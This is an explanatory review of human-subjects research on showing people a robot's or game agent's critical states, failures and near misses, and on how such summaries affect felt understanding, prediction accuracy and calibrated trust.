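# Showing people a robot's critical states, failures and near misses: felt understanding and accurate prediction

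## What does it mean to understand a robot, and how is that measured?

People who ride in, work beside or supervise robots need some idea of what the machine will do next. One way to help them is to show them examples of its behaviour, and researchers in robotics and psychology have tried to find out which examples help. The answer depends on what counts as understanding, because a person can feel that she understands a robot and still be bad at predicting what it will do.

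Suppose a passenger has watched a self-driving car for one minute, during which it kept its lane, overtook two slower cars and left sensible gaps. It is now approaching an empty pedestrian crossing, and she has to predict what it will do. She will probably say that it will drive on, since a competent driver would, and she may feel quite sure. But she hasn't seen the car at a crossing, so she is relying on her own idea of good driving, and she is wrong if the car stops at every crossing, empty or not. The car comes from an illustration by Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018) in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*. More minutes of the same road would not help her much. Walker, Forster and colleagues (2023) argue in *Trust in automated vehicles* that experience with an automated car should be measured by the range of situations a driver has met, rather than by hours or kilometres.

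### Agents, policies and rewards

The car is an agent, a system that chooses actions in sequence. A warehouse robot and a program that plays Pac-Man are agents too. An agent's state is its situation at one moment (for the car, its lane, its speed and the crossing ahead). Its policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, so "stop at every crossing" would be a small part of the car's policy. Many policies are based on a reward function, a set of scores that expresses the agent's objective and that the designers want its behaviour to maximise. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that receives a large reward for picking up dirt and a large penalty for falling down stairs. This trade-off may produce a cautious path when the dirt is near a staircase.

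A demonstration is an example of the agent's behaviour shown to a person. A simple reward function makes it easier to see what a demonstration can teach. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) used a delivery robot on a grid. The robot loses 1 point for each step and 3 for crossing a patch of mud, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. Participants knew which features counted but had to work out their weights. A viewer who sees the robot take two extra steps to go round the mud can infer that the mud penalty is at least as large as the penalty for two steps, but not how much larger. She might well expect the robot to take four extra steps too, but it would go straight through the mud because four steps would lose more points. Inferring rewards from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning.

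### What a study can measure

Felt understanding is how well people say they understand the agent. Measured understanding is how well they predict its behaviour in cases they have not seen.

Researchers usually measure felt understanding with a rating scale. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024), in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, asked people, "Do you feel that you now understand the game strategy?", with five possible answers. The "game strategy" was the robot's policy. The questionnaire in *Learning to Plan in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) asks people to rate how well they could predict the robot during the interaction, which records their impression rather than testing their predictions. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026) uses both a test and a rating. Viewers chose what a robot's signal meant from a list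 of options, a question with a right answer, and then rated how difficult the signal was to understand.

It is unclear what ratings of understanding measure. In pilot sessions, Narayan noticed that participants often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. If this is true in general, the ratings depend partly on whether people were just surprised, and examples chosen to surprise them will tend to be rated lower.

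Confidence is a narrower measure of how sure a person is that one particular prediction is right. Lee and colleagues collected it after every test in the 2022 study. Participants got 86% of the easy tests right and 40% of the hard ones, and their confidence fell as difficulty rose (a correlation of −0.36), so they had a modest sense of when they were likely to be wrong. Lee and colleagues also asked separately how much mental effort the demonstrations took. Effort should have its own scale because people who work hard may end up feeling either mastery or confusion. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) lists response time, a possible substitute for that scale, as easy to record but very noisy.

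The simplest test of measured understanding is accuracy. The person predicts the agent's next action, or its whole path, and the researcher counts the correct answers. Gyevnar and Towers warn that a next action can be easy to guess and that, in a task of many hundreds of actions, a single one reveals little about the larger plan. They also recommend a comparison group that gets no explanation, to show how accurate guessing alone would be. If the agent is competent, guesses may often be right. Someone who had never seen the passenger's car could predict most of its minute on the road just by expecting sensible driving, so the choice of test cases matters as much as the scoring.

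Other tests measure how well people understand the agent's objective. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, propose four tests in which people describe in their own words how the robot decides, pick the relevant features from a list and weight them, choose the best of several paths, and produce the best path themselves. A person may do well on one test and badly on another, for example by knowing the exact penalty for crossing mud but still planning a poor route.

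Counting right and wrong answers throws away how wrong they were, and regret puts that back. It is the reward that the predicted path loses against the best one:

regret = R(best path) − R(predicted path)

Suppose delivery earns 20 points, the direct route takes five steps and one crossing of mud, and the shortest way round adds four steps. The direct route is best, at 20 − 5 − 3 = 12 points. A viewer who predicts the way round has chosen a path worth 11, so her regret is 1. Another viewer, who expects the robot to wander for ten extra steps, has chosen a path worth 5, and his regret is 7. Marked simply as right or wrong, both get nothing. Sanneman and Shah divide regret by the reward of the best path and subtract the result from 1, which gives these two viewers 0.92 and 0.42. (The formula only makes sense when the best path earns a positive total.)

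Regret compares a viewer's prediction with the best path, so it measures how well the viewer predicts the robot only when the robot takes that path. If the robot is faulty, a viewer who correctly foresees a mistake would get a bad score. Studies of faulty agents therefore need to compare predictions with what the agent actually does.

Researchers can also record a decision, such as whether the person would take control from the robot in a given state. Huang and colleagues did this and also collected ratings of trust. Such decisions are close to what matters in practice, but they depend on the person's attitude to risk as well as on what she predicts the robot will do. A nervous passenger may grab the wheel even if she fully expects the car to brake in time.

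### Trust is something else

Trust in a robot is, roughly, the attitude that it will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Trust can fall while felt understanding rises, because a person can be very sure that a robot is bad. After the passenger has seen the car stop at three empty crossings, she may trust it less and feel, correctly, that she knows it better.

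*Understanding Is Key*, a study of railway signallers using an automated signalling system, found that their overall trust in it was neutral. But they all agreed that the system works well in normal running, and strongly disagreed that it works well under disruption. This is close to the calibrated trust that Walker and colleagues recommend as the goal, which means relying on a system where it does well and not where it does badly. Maximum trust would be a mistake with any system that sometimes fails.

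Some trust questionnaires include predictability in the trust score. The scale used in *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust*, a study of fully automated driving, has four items, one of which is how far people can predict the car's behaviour from moment to moment. *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of trust measures, describes another four-item scale built the same way. If a combined score of this kind falls after people watch a robot fail, the total doesn't show whether they think the robot is less capable or find it harder to predict. Separate scores can show this. In *Feasibility of a multimodal AI-based clinical assessment platform in emergency care*, people rated the system 4.12 out of 5 for being understandable and predictable, 3.92 for general trust and 3.62 for performance.

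### Confidence against accuracy

An invented example shows why a loss of confidence can be good news. A viewer watches smooth, successful demonstrations and then makes ten predictions. She is 90% sure of each and gets six right. After a set of harder examples she makes ten more, is 70% sure of each, and gets seven right. Her confidence has dropped by 20 points and her accuracy has risen by 10. Her overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy, was 30 points and is now zero. (In a real study one extra correct answer out of ten could easily be luck.)

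She is now well calibrated, but she still cannot tell which three of her predictions are wrong, because she gave all ten the same 70% confidence. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* (Pournaghdali, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) separates calibration from sensitivity, the ability to give correct answers more confidence than incorrect ones. Another viewer might be 85% sure of each of her seven correct predictions and 35% sure of each of the three wrong ones. Her average confidence is also 70%, but she knows when to be ready to brake. Lower confidence also does not have to mean lower felt understanding. Either viewer might say that she understands the robot better than before because she has learned where it is hard to predict.

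People can misidentify a program's goal and also misjudge how well they understand it. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a Ms. Pac-Man program to pursue four different goals. They then asked 100 people to identify the goal from an explanation, a task where guessing would be right 25% of the time. People answered correctly 53.0% of the time with video clips of the program in similar situations, and 28.7% with one-line descriptions of its next action. Yet they rated the two almost equally for understanding, at 3.56 and 3.50 out of 5. With the one-line descriptions, answers marked "very confident" were right only 20.8% of the time.

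The mismatch also appears outside games. In *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies of AI explanations and concluded that explanations improve felt understanding but have mixed effects on measured understanding. Psychologists have long known of a related gap, the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how things work in more detail than they do.

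### Four kinds of example and four outcomes

If smooth demonstrations leave people too sure of themselves, other examples might correct that, and four kinds come up repeatedly.

- A **critical state** is a state in which the choice of action matters much more than usual, by the agent's own estimate, as when the car in front brakes hard.
- A **failure case** is an example of something the agent really does and does badly, such as clipping the kerb on tight turns.
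- A **near miss** is an example that differs from a positive one in a single respect, which is enough to change the outcome; the term has nothing to do with narrowly avoided accidents.
- An **erroneous example** is behaviour the agent would not show, which a teacher presents as a wrong answer for the learner to find and correct.

A failure case and an erroneous example can look identical on screen. Both might show a robot driving through mud that it should avoid. A failure case shows what the robot actually does, so the viewer should expect to see it again. An erroneous example shows what people wrongly think the robot would do. Narayan took hers from the most common wrong answers in an earlier study, and the real robot would have gone round the mud. Someone who mistook such a clip for real behaviour would come away with a false belief about the robot.

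The hypothesis is that seeing a robot's critical states, failures and near misses, rather than demonstrations of it at its best, lowers people's felt understanding but makes their predictions more accurate. This is one of four possible outcomes. If it occurs, such examples would resemble what psychologists of learning call desirable difficulties, which are conditions that make learning slower or harder at the time but improve later memory or transfer.

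| | Accuracy rises | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|
| **Felt understanding rises** | People learn, and notice it | People feel surer and predict worse |
| **Felt understanding falls** | The hypothesised pattern | People are confused, and know it |

A result can be placed in the table only if the study took both measurements, and some results fall between two cells, as in the 2024 experiment by Lee and colleagues. Some of its 206 participants only watched demonstrations, while others also took tests, got feedback on their mistakes and saw extra demonstrations of whatever they had missed. Average regret was 0.42 in the first group and 0.24 in the second, a fall of 43%, but ratings of understanding did not differ significantly between the groups. The rating scale could register differences, since the same people gave 3.90 to the easier of the two robot tasks and 3.34 to the harder one. Better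 prediction with no significant change in felt understanding is half of what the hypothesis predicts.

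## What are critical states, and do they help people decide when to trust a robot?

Critical states are those where a robot's choice of action strongly affects the outcome, such as when the car in front of a self-driving car brakes hard. They make up a small part of most motorway journeys. With no other cars nearby, the self-driving car can speed up slightly, slow down slightly or drift within its lane without changing how the journey turns out. Huang and colleagues argue that people can learn most of what they need to know about a policy from the few critical states. They propose showing people those states, and the robot's action in each, before they decide whether to use the robot.

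They object to how people are usually introduced to a robot. A passenger hears that a car has driven more than a million miles without an accident, but she still doesn't know what kinds of situation it can't handle. She could find out by riding in it, but Huang (2019), in *Optimizing for Robot Transparency*, estimates that this might take hours or even days, all while relying on a car she doesn't understand.

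### How to find a critical state

Huang and colleagues give two definitions. One uses action values. The action value Q(s, a) is the agent's own estimate of the total reward it will collect if it takes action a in state s and the best available actions after that, with distant rewards counting for a little less. A state is critical if

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

where the maximum and the average run over all the actions available in that state, and t is a threshold that the researcher picks. The left-hand side is the reward the agent would expect to lose if it chose this one action at random.

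Here are invented values for a car with four actions.

| Action | Empty road | Car in front brakes hard |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 17 | 18 |
| Hold speed | 20 | −30 |
| Accelerate | 19 | −40 |
| Change lane | 20 | −8 |
| **Average** | 19 | −15 |
| **Best minus average** | 1 | 33 |

A random action loses the car an average of 1 point on the empty road and 33 points behind the braking car. With a threshold of 10, only the state with the braking car is critical.

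The other definition looks at the policy and ignores the values. Many learned policies don't fix a single action for each state but give each action a probability, and entropy measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. If the car picks each of its four actions 25% of the time on the empty road, the entropy is 2 bits, the most that four actions allow. If it brakes 97% of the time behind the braking car and splits the other 3% evenly, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. A state is critical on this definition if its entropy is below a threshold:

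H(π(·|s)) < t

Here π(·|s) is the policy's set of probabilities for state s, and H is their entropy.

The entropy definition fails with many ordinary policies. Standard training rewards the agent only for its score, so it may end up choosing the best action nearly every time, even where that action is better by a hair. Entropy is then close to zero everywhere and every state looks critical. Huang and colleagues therefore used maximum-entropy training, which pays the agent for acting unpredictably as well as for doing its task. At each step the agent earns

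R + α × H

where R is the ordinary reward and α sets how much randomness is worth. Suppose α is 1 point per bit. On the empty road, choosing evenly among the four actions costs 1 point and earns 2, so it pays. Behind the braking car the same 2 points would cost 33. The trained car therefore acts loosely where its choice hardly matters and firmly where it does, and low entropy becomes a real sign that a state is critical. Huang puts the case for such states as a summary simply: everywhere else, the policy has no strong preference to report.

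In practice, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than entropy, because a policy can earn the bonus for randomness without behaving randomly. For example, if a simulator caps steering commands at some maximum, a policy can spread its choices over many commands beyond the maximum, all of which turn the wheel by the same amount. The policy's entropy is then high even though the car's behaviour is fixed.

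A list of all the critical states would be long and repetitive, so they shortened it. For their driving study, they ran each policy for 10,000 time steps and kept the 10% of states with the largest value gaps. They then grouped these roughly 1,000 states into ten clusters and showed viewers the most critical state from each. They based the clusters on activity in the last hidden layer of the policy's neural network, so states in the same cluster might not seem similar to a person.

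Because this shortcut keeps a fixed 10%, every policy produces ten examples, even a policy for which hardly anything is critical. A situation that never came up in the 10,000 steps cannot appear among the ten, however large its value gap would have been.

### What a viewer can learn from the set

The agent's own estimates determine which states appear, so mistakes in the set can expose mistakes in the policy. Huang and colleagues describe three.

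- A **false positive** is a state that appears in the set although the viewer knows that the choice hardly matters there. A car might have a large value gap for slowing down when there is plenty of space ahead.
- A **false negative** is a state that the viewer knows to be critical but that is not critical for the policy. Stopping at a red light would be a serious one.
- A **wrong action** is a bad choice in a state that really is critical.

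Seeing such a set would have better prepared the passenger who wrongly expected her car to drive over an empty crossing. In Huang and colleagues' example, the car's critical states are a red light, a pedestrian on a crossing and an empty crossing, and it stops at all three. One person might refuse to ride in it because stopping at an empty crossing makes no sense to them. Another might accept the ride but notice that the set doesn't show a pedestrian walking across the road outside a crossing, and be ready to take over if that happens.

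They turn this into an argument about when to take control. Any state that comes up on the road falls into one of three cases:

1. The viewer does not think the state is critical. She doesn't mind what the robot does, so she leaves it alone.
2. She thinks the state is critical, and so it is for the policy. She has already seen and approved what the robot does there, so she leaves it alone.
3. She thinks the state is critical, but it is not critical for the policy. She should take over immediately.

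Someone who has not seen a robot's critical states can't tell which dangerous-looking moments the robot can handle and which require her to act, so she will take control too often or not often enough.

The logic is sound if the viewer knows all the robot's critical states, but she has seen only ten and has to infer the others. If no red light appears among the ten, red lights may not be critical for the car's policy, they may have been rare in the sample, or they may have been in a cluster represented by another state. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that generalising from the examples burdens the viewer, and that she also has to know the task well enough to judge what is critical. That knowledge seems fair to assume for driving, but less so for operating a chemical plant.

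### The Pong study

Huang and colleagues first tested how people react to each kind of mistake using the video game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. They recruited 72 people online and asked them which of six positions in the game were critical. Participants then learned something about a program that plays Pong, and said whether they would take control of the paddle in each position. They largely agreed that two positions were critical, both with the ball about to reach the paddle.

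The study had six groups of about twelve people each. Five each saw a different set of critical states that the researchers had put together by hand: one correct set, one with a false negative, one with a false positive, one with a milder false positive and one with a wrong action. The sixth group saw no states and read only that the program "wins in 95% of cases".

People who saw the wrong action rated the robot significantly worse than people who saw the correct set on whether they trusted it, whether they would deploy it and whether it needed their help (p < 0.0001 for each). They also took control more often, even in a position that was only slightly critical. False positives and false negatives did not significantly change the ratings. People who saw either of these took control somewhat more often in the two critical positions, but that could easily be chance (p = 0.11).

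This is a problem for the argument about when to take control, which depends on people noticing what is missing from the set. The false-negative set in Pong lacked any position in which the paddle had to move up at once, so a careful viewer should have expected the program to miss those balls. But a missing picture is much harder to notice than a paddle going the wrong way. Huang and colleagues suggest that because Pong is so simple, people assumed the program could handle situations they had not seen.

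People also took over when they didn't need to. Those who saw the correct set had watched the program do the right thing in positions similar to both critical positions in the test, but almost half of them still took control in the test. The group given only the 95% figure did so somewhat more often, so the states may have reassured some people, but seeing a good response once was not enough for many of them.

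### The driving study

The main study had 60 participants and used real learned policies in a simulated motorway seen from above. The car could only steer, and its task was to get past slower cars. One policy had trained for 10,000 rounds and crashed once per 700 time steps. The other had trained for 3,000 rounds and crashed once per 640. The rates were close partly because many crashes are unavoidable for a car that can't brake. But the weaker policy failed in a few simple traffic situations that the better one had mastered, and two of its ten critical states were false positives. The crash rates alone gave little reason to prefer either policy, so this was a good test of whether critical states provide extra information.

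Each participant judged both policies after seeing them in one of three ways. Twenty people saw each policy's ten critical states, twenty watched each policy drive for one minute, and twenty saw how each policy acted in randomly chosen states. They then rated on a five-point scale how likely they would be to take control in nine test situations, seven of which were critical.

People who saw the critical states were more inclined to take control from the weaker policy than from the better one (p = 0.001). Neither of the other groups differed significantly in how they treated the two policies. The gap between the policies depended on what people had seen (interaction, p = 0.005), which is the paper's best evidence that critical states help people tell a better robot from a worse one.

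The ratings were less clear. People who had seen critical states tended to favour the better policy on every question, but for trust the interaction was weak (p = 0.1) and the follow-up comparisons were not significant. They did agree more with the better policy's choice of what was crucial (p = 0.01), so they had apparently noticed that some of the weaker policy's critical states were odd. That analysis included only people who had seen critical states, so it can't show whether other examples would have worked as well.

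Seeing critical states also raised trust overall. Across the seven critical situations, people who had seen them were less likely to take control of either policy than people in the other two groups. This makes sense, since they had just watched a car handle a series of tricky moments, mostly well, which is more reassuring than unsettling. But the weaker policy fails in at least two of the seven test situations, and people who had seen its critical states were more willing to leave it in control than people who had seen a minute of ordinary driving. Because the result pools all seven situations, it doesn't show whether they would have stepped in where the policy fails.

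The study is therefore evidence about calibrated trust. People trusted both policies more and, separately, distinguished between them better. The second effect is the useful one. Huang and colleagues did not ask people how well they understood the car or have them predict its next move, so the study is not evidence that decisive moments lower felt understanding, and its result does not belong in the table of four outcomes.

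### HIGHLIGHTS

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, arrived at nearly the same idea in the same year. Their model was the video reel that sports scouts make of a player's best moments, except that their reel was meant to include failures too. They score the importance of a state as the gap between the best action and the worst:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Using the worst action instead of the average can change how states rank. Suppose the invented car is driving beside a concrete barrier. Braking, holding speed and accelerating are worth 19, 20 and 19, while changing lane would mean hitting the barrier and is worth −40. Best minus worst is 60, which ranks this state slightly above the one with the braking car, at 58. Yet every action except changing lane is safe. Best minus average gives 15.5 for the barrier and 33 for the braking car, which seems a better ranking. Amir and Amir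 concede that their score works poorly where there are many possible actions, since an agent would never consider the worst of them.

Critical states have no standard definition. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found eight works on critical states, which define them differently. One line of work picks the states that most influenced the agent's training. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020) chose clips to show an agent's limitations as well as its abilities.

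HIGHLIGHTS shows short clips, whereas Huang and colleagues showed single states. The program runs the agent through 50 games, keeps the five most important states, and adds the moments before and after each to make a 40-step clip. The five clips could all show the same sort of scene. To avoid this, a variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state with the most similar one already kept, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. A less important scene can then stay in because no other clip resembles it.

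Amir and Amir tested the reels with three Ms. Pac-Man programs that had trained for different lengths of time and scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. Participants watched reels of two programs and chose one to play on their behalf, earning a 10-cent bonus if they chose the better player. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of the game, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips misled participants when they compared the strongest program with the weakest, which should have been the easiest comparison. Participants often described the strongest program as reckless, so Amir and Amir suspect that it took more risks early in the game.

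In a second experiment, 48 people compared the basic reel with the more varied one. The varied reel raised the odds of a correct answer about fourfold on the hardest choice, which was between the two weaker programs. When people explained this choice, they often mentioned that the weakest program's reel showed it being eaten by a ghost.

In the second experiment, people chose better with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. The same thing happened in the first experiment when they compared the strongest program with the middle one. Amir and Amir's explanation is that viewers of a short reel don't know what it left out, so a poor reel can feel as complete as a good one. Better choices without more confidence would be half of the hypothesised pattern, though confidence in one choice is not the same as felt understanding. People's ratings of the reels are also some evidence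 against the pattern, because they tended to rate HIGHLIGHTS as more helpful than the alternatives, significantly so for the strongest program, and probably would not have done so if it had left them puzzled.

The advantage does not carry over to every task. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) asked people to work out an agent's priorities, such as whether a car put speed ahead of staying in the right-hand lane. HIGHLIGHTS improved accuracy in Pac-Man (159 participants across four conditions) compared with clips of states the agent met often, but made no significant difference in a motorway simulator (127 participants). Septon and colleagues suggest that the motorway offers too few different ways to behave for the choice of clips to matter. Bar charts of the separate rewards behind each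 decision improved accuracy more than HIGHLIGHTS did in both settings, but people who had the charts were no more confident or satisfied than people who had watched the HIGHLIGHTS clips.

### Starting the robot somewhere new

Critical states come from situations the agent has already met, so they may not help people predict what it will do in a new setting. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, tested this in a grid of four connected rooms. They trained an agent to reach a goal starting from one room. It did well from there but usually failed when they started it in a different room.

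Participants watched ten videos and then answered ten questions. One group saw random runs from the familiar room. Another saw runs containing the ten lowest-entropy states, which is the critical-state method with the entropy definition. For a third group, Frost and colleagues paused the agent partway through a run, had a separate program steer it to another part of the grid, and let it carry on from there. They call these counterfactual states because they show what the agent would do in places it does not normally go.

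In the first task, people saw the agent in the new room and chose which of three continuations was its own. One of the false continuations always reached the goal, and the other failed in a visibly different way. People who guessed at random would be right a third of the time.

| Videos shown | Chose the real behaviour (10 people per group) | Predicted success or failure (17 to 21 people per group) |
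|---|---|---|
| Random runs | 4% | 63.2% |
| Critical states | 14.6% | 64.1% |
| Varied starting points | 36.4% | 69.0% |

People who had watched the critical states did much worse than chance, which means they had learned something false from the videos, most likely that the agent was competent. They had repeatedly seen it succeed from its familiar room, and the false continuations also showed it succeeding. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. None of the runs shown to the random or critical groups entered the room used in the test, so those runs could not have corrected the assumption.

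The experiment had only ten people in each group. Some of the videos shown to the group that saw varied starting points had the agent in the test room itself, which was close to showing them the answers. Even so, this group scored 36.4%, barely better than guessing. In the second task, where participants predicted only whether the agent would reach its goal, the three groups did not differ significantly. The experiment is therefore weak support for showing varied examples, but it is a serious warning that critical states can mislead people when conditions change. Frost and colleagues point out that the two methods could be combined by picking critical states from a wider range of starting points.

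Their study also casts doubt on the driving result, because Huang and colleagues tested people on the same motorway that had produced the critical states. Huang and colleagues suspected that a policy with senseless critical states would fail in unfamiliar conditions even if it had performed well so far, but they left the question open. The agent in the four rooms shows that it is unsafe to assume a policy with sensible critical states will succeed in unfamiliar conditions, since its choices at critical moments in its familiar room did not reveal how it would fail elsewhere.

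### Letting viewers choose the clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets viewers search for the clips they want, so an algorithm doesn't have to predict what they need to know. Viewers use drop-down menus to describe how a clip should start, how it should end and what should happen in between. For example, a viewer can request clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system searches a library of recorded driving and returns up to four matches at a time. In a usability test, laypeople with about ten minutes of training answered six questions about such queries, and on four of them they were correct around 90% of the time.

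Amitai and colleagues then compared the system with the varied version of HIGHLIGHTS on a fault-finding task. They built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other cars. Participants first watched two videos of the fault and guessed what triggered it. They then used one of the two systems to check their guesses and gave a final answer. An exact answer earned 3 points, and a partly correct one earned 1. A first answer that listed the exact trigger among several guesses earned 2. The participants were 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning. Eight used queries and five watched HIGHLIGHTS.

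| | Queries (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before checking | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score after checking | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exact trigger in the final answer | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of videos watched while checking | 30 | 47 |

The HIGHLIGHTS group watched more video but ended up further from the truth. Three of its five members had identified the right trigger, then dropped it for a vaguer one. Several complained that the clips tended to show the moments around a crash without what led up to it. One would expect this from a method that selects high-stakes states, since the cause of a fault may lie in a state where the agent estimates that little is at stake.

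These numbers are too small for a statistical test, and the groups were uneven from the start. Some of the fall in the HIGHLIGHTS group also comes from the scoring. Three of its members began with 2 points for listing the right trigger among several guesses, but the final answer had to be a single guess, so their scores could only rise to 3 (one did) or fall to 1 or 0 (two did). The paper's first author also sat with every participant and encouraged them to think aloud, which may have influenced how they worked.

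The people who used queries performed better, were more satisfied and felt more in control. The researchers judged that six of the eight changed their confidence for good reason. Two became more sure after finding the trigger, while four became less sure because they had to revise their ideas or realised that they had not found the exact answer. Three of the five people who watched HIGHLIGHTS also lost confidence, but because they could not find the clips they needed. One of them said they needed a way to prove their idea wrong, and that a hundred more videos would not help.

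## Does seeing a robot's failures make people's predictions more accurate?

Three of the five people who used HIGHLIGHTS to investigate a faulty car abandoned the correct explanation after watching a long run of crashes. People can watch a robot fail without understanding why, and how much seeing failures helps them depends on what else they see and what they then have to predict.

Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, compared many ways of mixing an agent's good and bad moments. They used Frogger, a video game in which the player steers frogs, one at a time, across a busy road and then across a river by jumping on logs. The player has three lives and completes a level by getting two frogs to the lilypads on the far side. They trained three agents with different weaknesses to play the game.

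- The **tuned agent** could see cars at a moderate distance. It played best, reaching level 4.6 on average.
- The **far-sighted agent** could see cars from much further away, which made it so cautious on the road that it kept running out of moves. It lost 70% of its lives this way and reached level 2.0 on average.
- The **water-avoiding agent** had a penalty of 10,000 points for dying in the river, where the other two had a penalty of 200. It stayed out of the river, so it never reached a lilypad and never left level 1.

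### How to find hard moments

Three of their measures tend to pick out difficult moments. The first looks for low values. The value V(s) is the agent's estimate of the total reward it will collect from state s onwards, and a state is a low-value moment if

V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every state s′ that can come next.

Suppose a frog's position is worth 2,000 points and the positions it can reach next are worth 2,000, 2,300 and 2,600. This is a low-value moment because none of the next positions is worth less. It isn't necessarily a critical state, because the choice of action may hardly matter there.

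The second measure, uncertainty, selects the states where the agent's choices had the highest entropy, while the entropy definition of critical states selects those with the lowest. Sequeira and Gervasio included choices from training, so an uncertain moment may be one the agent struggled with early on and has since mastered.

The third measure counts how often the agent visited each state and picks the rarest. A state may be rare because the agent learned to avoid it after a bad experience, or just because it is hard to reach.

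These are better called "hard moments" than "failures", because none of them has to be a failure. For the tuned agent, the low-value moments included the starting position just after a frog had died, but also just after a frog had reached a lilypad. Each clip ran from ten steps before the chosen moment to ten steps after it, so some viewers would have seen a death and others a success.

A more direct way to find failures is to look for moments that turn out worse than the agent's own estimate. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, later added a measure that can do this. It takes the reward the agent has just received, adds the value of the new state, slightly discounted for delay, and subtracts the value of the old one. Suppose a frog on a log near the lilypads is in a state worth 4,900 points. It falls in, loses 200 points and starts again from a position worth 3,000. Ignoring the discount,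 the result is −200 + 3,000 − 4,900 = −2,100, a clear setback. Sequeira and Gervasio tested the new measures only on agents and didn't show any clips to people.

### What hard moments did to people's judgements

The 2020 study compared eleven kinds of video summary. Six contained four clips of a single kind: low-value, high-value, uncertain, certain, infrequent or frequent moments. Three combined two clips of one kind with two of its opposite, such as low-value and high-value moments. Another had one clip of each of the six kinds. The last was a single longer sequence that began at a low-value moment and ended at a high-value one.

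Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 people online and dropped five who did badly in a quiz on the rules or rushed, which left 77. Each person saw six of the eleven kinds of summary, with the three agents side by side. They judged where each agent spent its time, where it needed practice, whether it could reach advanced levels and whether it needed help. These questions are about general ability, so they test understanding more loosely than asking people to predict the agent's next move would.

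Low-value and uncertain moments changed people's judgements the most, but whether they made the judgements more accurate depended on the agent. Sequeira and Gervasio scored the judgements by their distance from the agent's real performance, where 0 is a match and 1 is no overlap. When people judged whether the far-sighted agent could reach advanced levels, the distance was 0.95 after high-value clips and 0.48 after low-value ones. For the tuned agent, the distance was greater after low-value clips (0.56) than after high-value ones (0.27), because people who saw only its hard moments underrated it.

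They also checked whether people at least got the differences between the three agents right. In this table, 0 means that the pattern of people's ratings across the agents matched the pattern of the agents' real performance.

| Clips shown | "Can reach advanced levels" | "Needs help" |
|---|---|---|
| Low-value | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| High-value | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Low- and high-value | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Uncertain | 0.04 | 0.21 |
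| Certain | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain and certain | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Infrequent | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Frequent | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent and frequent | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| One of each kind | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Single sequence | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The half-and-half mixtures did not do badly on either question, whereas low-value, infrequent and frequent clips each did badly on at least one. This is a good reason to mix hard moments with easy ones, but it is less clear that the hard moments helped. Clips of moments where the agent reliably did the same thing (certain moments) worked better on both questions than the mixture of certain and uncertain moments.

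Ratings of the water-avoiding agent were 0.98 or 0.99 away from the truth on both questions about ability, whichever summary people had watched, but the scoring nearly guarantees this. The agent lost all three lives on level 1 in every game, so its real performance did not vary, while ratings from dozens of people always vary somewhat. The distance between a single point and a spread of ratings is close to 1 even when the average rating is right.

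The question about practice had a different fault. Its answer key counted the agent's deaths in each region, and this agent never died in the river because it stayed out. A viewer who correctly answered that the agent needed practice on the river would have lowered the score.

### Hard moments and confidence

Participants also rated how confident they were in their answers. The kind of summary had no significant overall effect on these ratings (p = 0.047, against the threshold of 0.01 set by Sequeira and Gervasio). Participants were most confident after seeing the single sequence and least confident after seeing the summary with one clip of each kind (p = 0.00075 for the difference), but this is only tentative evidence because the overall test missed its threshold.

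If the gap is real, it goes against the hypothesis. The people who saw one clip of each kind were the least sure of their answers and judged the agents poorly. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety of moments confused these viewers, and that they underrated the agents because half of the clips showed hard moments. People who saw the single sequence were the most confident and compared the agents fairly accurately. That sequence also began with the agent in difficulty, but it showed how the agent got out of it.

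Low confidence can therefore be a sign of plain confusion. A designer who saw confidence fall after adding failures to a summary could not conclude that viewers had learned anything. (Sequeira and Gervasio did not measure felt understanding.)

### Descriptions of how a robot fails

*How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) described failures in words instead of showing clips of them beforehand. A robot foundation model lets a robot attempt many different tasks on request. The study used real test results for 16 household tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate, with success rates from 20% to 100%.

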